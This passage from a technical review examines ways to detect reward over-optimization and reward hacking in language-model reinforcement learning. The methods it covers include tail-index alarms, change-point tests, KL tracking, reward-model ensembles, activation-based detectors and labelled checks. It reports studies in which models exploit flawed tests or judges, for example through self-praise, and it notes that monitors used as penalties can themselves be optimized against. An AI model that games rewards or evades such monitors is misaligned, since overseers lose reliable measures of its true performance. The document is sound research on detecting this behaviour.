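Other work suggests that this problem can remain even when a method is accurate on average. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER's slope estimates with those of a method that guarantees its results. CLEVER's estimates were only about 1% too low on average, but at one point while one network was being trained, it gave a value of about 127, when every other estimate was below 4. The guaranteed method showed that this value was wrong, which CLEVER's output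 alone could not do. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan, 2020) proved that even approximating the Lipschitz constants that CLEVER estimates is computationally hard for a common type of network, so a fast sampling method is unlikely to work for all such networks.

### Which conditions do reward scores meet?

Tail-shape diagnostics have worked where large values are the problem or directly measure it. A huge importance weight makes an average unstable, and a high elicitation probability means that a harmful response is likely. However, a high reward score may belong to a good response, and the tail of the scores can differ from the tail of the reward model's error.

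Importance sampling also determines the scale on which to measure the tail. Taking logarithms of the weights would change k̂, but the average uses the weights themselves, so only their tail matters. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, and a transformation that preserves the ranking can still change ξ, so best-of-N gives no reason to prefer the ξ from one scale over another.

Best-of-N does meet SPOT's condition of a stable distribution, but reinforcement learning does not.

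A warning's reliability also depends on how far it has to extrapolate. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling assesses the sample already drawn, and SPOT extrapolates only slightly beyond its data. Jones and colleagues extrapolate further and sometimes make large errors. A diagnostic would have the same difficulty detecting a reward-model defect absent from the sample as CLEVER has with a narrow ramp.

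Vehtari and colleagues could set a cutoff because they knew the correct averages in their simulations. Researchers could do the same for reward models by recording ξ and where true utility peaks for each of many models and tasks. None of the tail-based selection rules from 2026 has a cutoff for ξ set this way.

One use of k̂ on reward scores meets most of these conditions. An auditor could estimate the optimized policy's true utility before any training by labeling responses from the starting model and weighting each one by e^(s/β), the factor from the exact solution of KL-penalized training. These are importance weights, so k̂ would show whether the estimate is reliable. If scores are exponential with mean 1, the tail index of the weights is 1/β. The rule for minimum sample sizes then requires about 100 responses for β = 2 and about 100,000 for β = 1.25.

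In this role, k̂ would warn that the labels can't predict the effect of training, not that utility will fall. The method also works only for policies close to the starting model. Vehtari and colleagues cite proofs that importance sampling with raw weights needs roughly e^KL draws, where KL is the divergence of the target from the proposal. A KL divergence of 10 would require about 22,000 labelled responses, and a divergence of 55, where the earlier reinforcement-learning example peaked, would require nearly 10^24.

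## Could a tail-shape alarm work during reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning changes the model after every batch, so the scores at step 500 come from a different distribution than those at step 5. A tail-shape alarm can work only if over-optimization changes the tail recognizably and early enough for the operator to react.

### What ideal training does to the tail

The exact solution of KL-penalized training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(s/β). If the starting scores are Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the new density is proportional to

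e^(−(s − μ)²/(2σ²)) × e^(s/β).

Completing the square gives another Gaussian density with mean μ + σ²/β and the same variance. Lowering β shifts the distribution towards higher scores without changing its shape, so the tail index ξ stays at zero however far training goes.

An operator would see this only if the threshold moved with the scores. If the threshold stays at the starting policy's 95th percentile while the average score rises by two standard deviations, the estimated shape parameter falls from −0.13 to −0.49, even though the distribution's shape has not changed. These estimates come from a generalized Pareto fit that matches the mean and variance of the exceedances.

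Exponential scores with mean 1 have density e^(−s), which training turns into an exponential density with mean β/(β − 1). That mean is 2 at β = 2, 5 at β = 1.25 and 11 at β = 1.1. At β = 1 the reweighted density no longer falls, and no optimum exists. The tail grows longer as β falls toward 1, but ξ stays at zero and gives no warning. The scale of a generalized Pareto fit would give one, because the reciprocal of the scale falls linearly as 1/β rises and reaches zero at β = 1.

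There are exceptions. If the density of starting scores above 1 is proportional to s^(−3)·e^(−s), the optimum at β = 1 is a power law with ξ = 0.5. If the starting scores already follow a power law, no optimum exists for any β. An audit before training could reveal this danger.

The earlier half-and-half mixture of correct responses (mean 1, standard deviation 1) and incorrect ones (mean 0, standard deviation 1.4) illustrates what happens during over-optimization. The reweighting multiplies the total weight of a Gaussian group with mean m and standard deviation d by e^(m/β + d²/(2β²)). The odds of a correct response therefore become e^(1/β − 0.48/β²).

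| β | KL divergence | Correct responses | Average score of correct minus incorrect | Local shape at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 59% | 0.52 | −0.17 |
| 0.96 | 0.77 | 63% | 0 | −0.13 |
| 0.48 | 3.2 | 50% | −1.00 | −0.21 |
| 0.33 | 8.1 | 21% | −1.88 | −0.22 |

True utility peaks at β = 0.96 and then collapses. The local shape rises by only 0.07 before the peak and returns to about its starting value as utility falls. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.07 would take about 44,000 responses at each of two checkpoints, according to Zhou's sample-size formula.

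### How real training differs

Training only approximates this solution, and it samples a limited number of responses. Training can also make a rare kind of response common. Suppose scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that one response in a million uses a trick that always scores 6. Under the exact solution, the trick accounts for 0.02% of responses at β = 1, 0.26% at β = 2/3, 2.2% at β = 1/2 and 42% at β = 1/3.

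Fitting the top 5% of scores as before gives a tail-shape estimate of −0.13 before training, then −0.02, 0.15 and −0.31 at the first three of those values of β. At β = 1/3, the 95th percentile falls on the trick's score, so no useful fit is possible. An alarm set at 0.1 would go off while the trick was still rare, which is the best case for a tail-shape warning. But when the estimate peaks, a batch of 512 responses contains only one or two examples of the trick, and the estimate soon turns negative. The estimate would also rise in the same way if the rare response were a real discovery, such as a better way to solve the problem.

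The operator has one advantage because training can reinforce only responses it has sampled and scored. A complete log of training scores therefore includes an exploit's score by the time training can start making that exploit more common.

A loss of diversity during training also makes the tail harder to measure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes entropy, the uncertainty in the model's choice of each token, falling from about 0.4 to below 0.05. Similar responses get similar scores, so a batch contains fewer independent exceedances than a diverse batch of the same size. If all the responses to a prompt get the same score, those scores have no tail to fit.

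Many training rewards also have a ceiling. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models with a reward equal to the fraction of tests that a program passed. As more programs pass every test, more scores equal 1, and the fitted index reflects the ceiling.

Standardizing the scores for each prompt, as GRPO does, also creates an artificial ceiling, so a monitor should use the raw scores.

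Zhang and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a test of tail shape during training. They let a language model search for nonsensical strings that a reward model overrated. With a KL penalty, quality rose and then fell, and the targeted reward model's scores had a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. Rényi penalties reduced both effects.

This result links longer tails to over-optimization but doesn't establish which came first. Zhang and colleagues compared an average of the exponentiated scores with its value for a normal distribution. Light-tailed distributions, such as the exponential distribution, can also exceed that value, so exceeding it doesn't show that a tail is heavy. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested a tail index as an alarm during reinforcement learning.

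### False alarms from repeated checks

Suppose ξ never changes and the operator tests it after each of 100 batches, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. A hundred tests is not many, since Zhang and colleagues evaluated the policy every 10 steps for up to 1,500 steps in their main experiments. Testing ξ at each evaluation would mean up to 150 tests.

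To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the operator has to reduce the chance per check to about 0.05%. For a normally distributed estimate, this doubles the alarm level from 1.64 to 3.29 standard errors above the expected value. With 1,024 responses per check and a true ξ of zero, the level rises from 0.23 to 0.46. The operator would need four times as many responses to keep it at 0.23.

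The operator could instead wait for three alarms in a row at the 5% level, which would happen by chance in about 1% of runs with 100 checks. But if each check had a 50% chance of detecting a real change, getting three alarms in a row would take 14 checks on average, or about 140 steps with a check every 10 steps.

*Change-point tests* combine evidence from many batches. *Test for tail index change in stationary time series* (2009) describes a cumulative-sum test that tracks the Hill estimate as observations accumulate. If the tail index is constant and the sample is large, the path behaves like Brownian motion, a standard model of random drift, so we can calculate how far it should move by chance. *Change-point tests for the tail parameter* (2020) develops tests for a class of long-memory series, in which even observations far apart in time remain related.

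These tests look back over a completed series. A rough calculation shows how much data a similar test would need with generalized Pareto fits and a ξ near zero. If the index changes by Δ after a fraction t of the series, the test has about even odds of detecting the change when

√k × t(1 − t) × Δ = 1.36,

where k is the total number of exceedances and 1.36 is the usual critical value at the 5% level. For a change of 0.1 halfway through, k is about 3,000, or 60,000 responses with a threshold at the 95th percentile. If only the last tenth of the series comes after the change, as in a prompt warning, the test needs about 23,000 exceedances, or 460,000 responses.

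For continuous monitoring, the operator can use a running total,

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − a),

and raise an alarm when it passes a set level. Here zₜ is the latest estimate's distance above its normal value in standard errors, and a is an allowance that keeps the total near zero when nothing has changed. Small but persistent increases add up, while isolated ones fade.

Even this method is slow at ordinary batch sizes. The 325 coding runs in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) averaged about 257 responses per step, which would leave about 13 scores above the 95th percentile. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 steps, standard approximations give an average delay of about 130 steps for a rise in ξ of 0.05, 50 for 0.1 and 18 for 0.2. Real delays would be longer, because these figures assume unbiased, normally distributed estimates and an allowance chosen for the exact size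 of each rise.

Reward hacking can spread in less time than that. In Beigi and colleagues' main experiment, the share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%, while the share that passed the flawed training tests rose to 86%. Most of the rise in hacking came in the last 60 steps.

All these tests also use an unchanging tail as the baseline. But training is supposed to change the policy, so a correctly detected change in ξ may be unrelated to over-optimization.

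### KL divergence and disagreement between reward models

Tracking KL divergence takes little extra computation because training with a KL penalty already calculates it. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies of two sizes peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so an operator who knew where similar runs had peaked could use that value as a limit. Without such runs, the operator has no general value at which to stop.

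*What Broke & Why* treats a sudden jump in KL divergence as a frequent sign of reward hacking or instability. It says that such signals, including falling entropy and a shrinking spread of rewards, usually appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. But during over-optimization the training reward may keep rising while true utility falls, so this lead time doesn't show when the warning comes relative to the peak in true utility. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that a policy can adopt a rare but rewarded habit, such as a flattering tone, with little effect on overall KL divergence.

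KL divergence can also provide indirect evidence about the tail. If the starting scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average score by more than σ√(2 × KL). A larger gain means the starting scores were not Gaussian. In the example of the trick that scores 6, the gain exceeds this limit by less than 1% when the trick makes up 2.2% of responses and by 8% when it makes up 42%. This check doesn't require fitting a tail, but it gives a late warning.

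Disagreement between reward models is a more direct sign of error. An *ensemble* scores each response with several separately trained reward models, and their scores may diverge when a response is unlike their training data. The operator can train the policy to maximize the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles of reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on data with a quarter of the labels wrong. With a small KL penalty, performance stayed close to its best even after 10,000 training steps. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three full reward models with a design that needs fewer computing resources because three scoring heads share one network. The two had similar gold scores, and both avoided the decline seen with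 a single reward model.

These results are about preventing over-optimization and do not show how early a rise in disagreement would warn of it. Disagreement also reveals only errors that differ between models. If all the models in the ensemble have learned from the same data that longer answers are better, they can overrate padding by a similar amount.

### Signals inside the reward model and the policy

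Some researchers look for unusual internal activity instead of unusual scores. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers and learns to keep only information that helps predict human preferences. Its Cluster Separation Index groups the trained policy's responses in this compressed space and measures how far the groups are from the starting model's responses. The index rose sharply when outliers appeared.

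*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaced that index with a simpler one. It uses each response's distance from the average of the starting model's responses, adjusted for how much each internal dimension normally varies and how the dimensions vary together. A response counts as an outlier if less than 1% of the starting model's responses would be that far from the average. The warning signal is the share of responses that are outliers.

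Counting outliers needs much less data than estimating a tail index. With 512 responses and a normal outlier rate of 1%, the operator expects about five outliers. If the rate triples, the expected number rises to about 15. At the normal rate, 15 or more outliers would appear in about three checks out of 10,000.

Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking were consistently outliers in the compressed space. The share of outliers was low early in training and then rose sharply with an ordinary reward model. But the measure counts outliers as they appear, so this rise doesn't establish a lead time before quality peaks. Distance also measures novelty rather than harm. The method needs this special kind of reward model, because outliers inside an ordinary one did not reliably correspond to hacking.

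Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measured activations inside the policy instead. They summed the absolute values of the activations entering the language model's final layer and subtracted the same sum for the activations leaving it. The *energy loss* is this difference averaged over the tokens of a response. It rose gradually during training in all three language models in their main analysis, and it rose most in responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacking.

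Energy loss rises even while training is helping, so an alarm would need a cutoff for how large an increase is excessive. Miao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, greater energy loss lowers an upper limit on how much a response can depend on its prompt, but a response doesn't necessarily become less relevant when that limit falls. They used energy loss mainly as a training penalty. On one set of helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the model trained with the penalty in 76% of comparisons and the model trained without it in 7%.

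### Monitors built to detect reward hacking

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created training runs in which they knew roughly when hacking began. A language model judged each response, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They recorded the score with and without the bonus. They counted hacking as having begun once the gap between the two average scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had both passed set levels. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

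The added error in these runs is always 0 or 0.5, so it has no extreme values, but it still hurt performance. The model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a judge that rewarded self-praise.

The table compares the known onsets with the steps that three detectors identified without access to the separate scores. The first detector is an AI agent that compares responses from different stages of training and runs its own analyses. The other two are fixed monitors that examine one step at a time, one with the visible scores and one without them.

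| Training task and rewarded feature | Known onset | Agent | Fixed monitor | Fixed monitor with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 | 290 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 132 | 169 | 190 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 383 | 283 | 263 |
| Health, certain words | 91 | 86 | Missed | Missed |
| Health, tone | 68 | 75 | Missed | Missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed | Missed |

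With access to the scores, the fixed monitor still missed the same three runs, and its estimates for the others were further off on average. The agent did much better, but it found the onset by comparing early responses with later ones, so its accuracy does not show how soon it would have raised an alarm in a live run.

Beigi and colleagues looked for a sign that comes before visible hacking. At each checkpoint they gave the model a programming task and a proposed solution, and asked whether the solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how a program could pass without solving the task. Other language models graded the answers. The model got better first at judging correctness, then at predicting test results, and then at describing exploits, all before hacking became frequent. Checkpoints with high grades but little hacking were followed by checkpoints with a lot of hacking.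 The grades therefore gave early warning, but an operator needs questions suited to the task, and a model that can describe an exploit does not always use it.

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a detector for reward hacking before reinforcement learning began. Another language model wrote examples of honest and dishonest solutions to coding tasks. The researchers passed these through the starting model, GPT-OSS-20B, and trained the detector on the resulting internal activations. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, they applied the unchanged detector to 553 new responses. It flagged every response labelled as hacking and wrongly flagged 14 others, ten of which contained reasoning related to an exploit. The test compared a model before and after training, so it doesn't establish when the detector would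 first have raised an alarm. The method also requires someone to anticipate the kind of hacking.

Any monitor that influences training may stop being useful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a measure used as a penalty or a stopping rule comes under optimization pressure. Ustaomeroglu and Qu offer some evidence against this. When they used their detector to guide training, hacking stayed near zero, even over twice the original number of steps. A tail-shape alarm that only stops a run would put less pressure on the policy than a penalty would. But developers who kept trying new settings until no alarm went off would be selecting for runs that don't trigger it.

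The operator can also try to predict before training when hacking will become common. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of responses exploit a loophole. Onset varied widely between training settings and between repeated runs with the same settings, and a higher initial rate of hacking did not always mean an earlier onset. Their simulator learned from ten runs of a small model and predicted the median onset for a larger one with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for predictions based on five real runs of the larger model. The method still needs a reliable way to recognize hacking in the runs it learns from.

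A stopping rule that must be safe in every case can sacrifice a lot of reward. In small simulated environments, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule based on the largest possible difference between the proxy and true reward functions. The rule prevented over-optimization every time, but its average loss ranged from 10% to 44% of the achievable reward across environments.

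### Checking true utility during training

Labelling a sample of responses at regular intervals gives the most direct warning. If about half of responses are correct, an 80% chance of detecting a fall of five percentage points between two checkpoints requires about 1,240 labels at each checkpoint. Detecting a fall of 20 points requires only about 80 at each. Occasional small samples can therefore detect a collapse like the one in the coding experiment, but not a slow decline.

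An AI judge can lower the cost. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes training an image generator while a vision-language model checks for reward hacking at fixed intervals. On 200 test cases, three such models agreed with human experts 84% to 90.5% of the time. Each check cost $0.015, and the checks made up 0.4% of the total training cost. Such a judge is itself a proxy, so it needs occasional comparison with human labels, especially if it shares the reward model's biases.

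Labels can also warn before true utility falls. Under the exact solution of KL-penalized training, lowering β raises average utility only while utility and score are positively correlated under the current policy. When responses are either correct or incorrect, average utility peaks where the correct and incorrect responses have the same average score. In the Gaussian mixture, the gap between those averages shrinks from 1 before training to 0.52 at β = 2 and zero at the peak.

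With labels for 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses at each checkpoint, the standard error of the gap is about 0.17, so the operator could begin to see the gap closing while accuracy was still rising. The local shape had moved by only 0.03 at that point. The comparison has to use responses to the same prompts, because scores for different prompts may not have the same zero. Real training also follows the exact solution only roughly, and a new exploit could reverse the gap before the next check.
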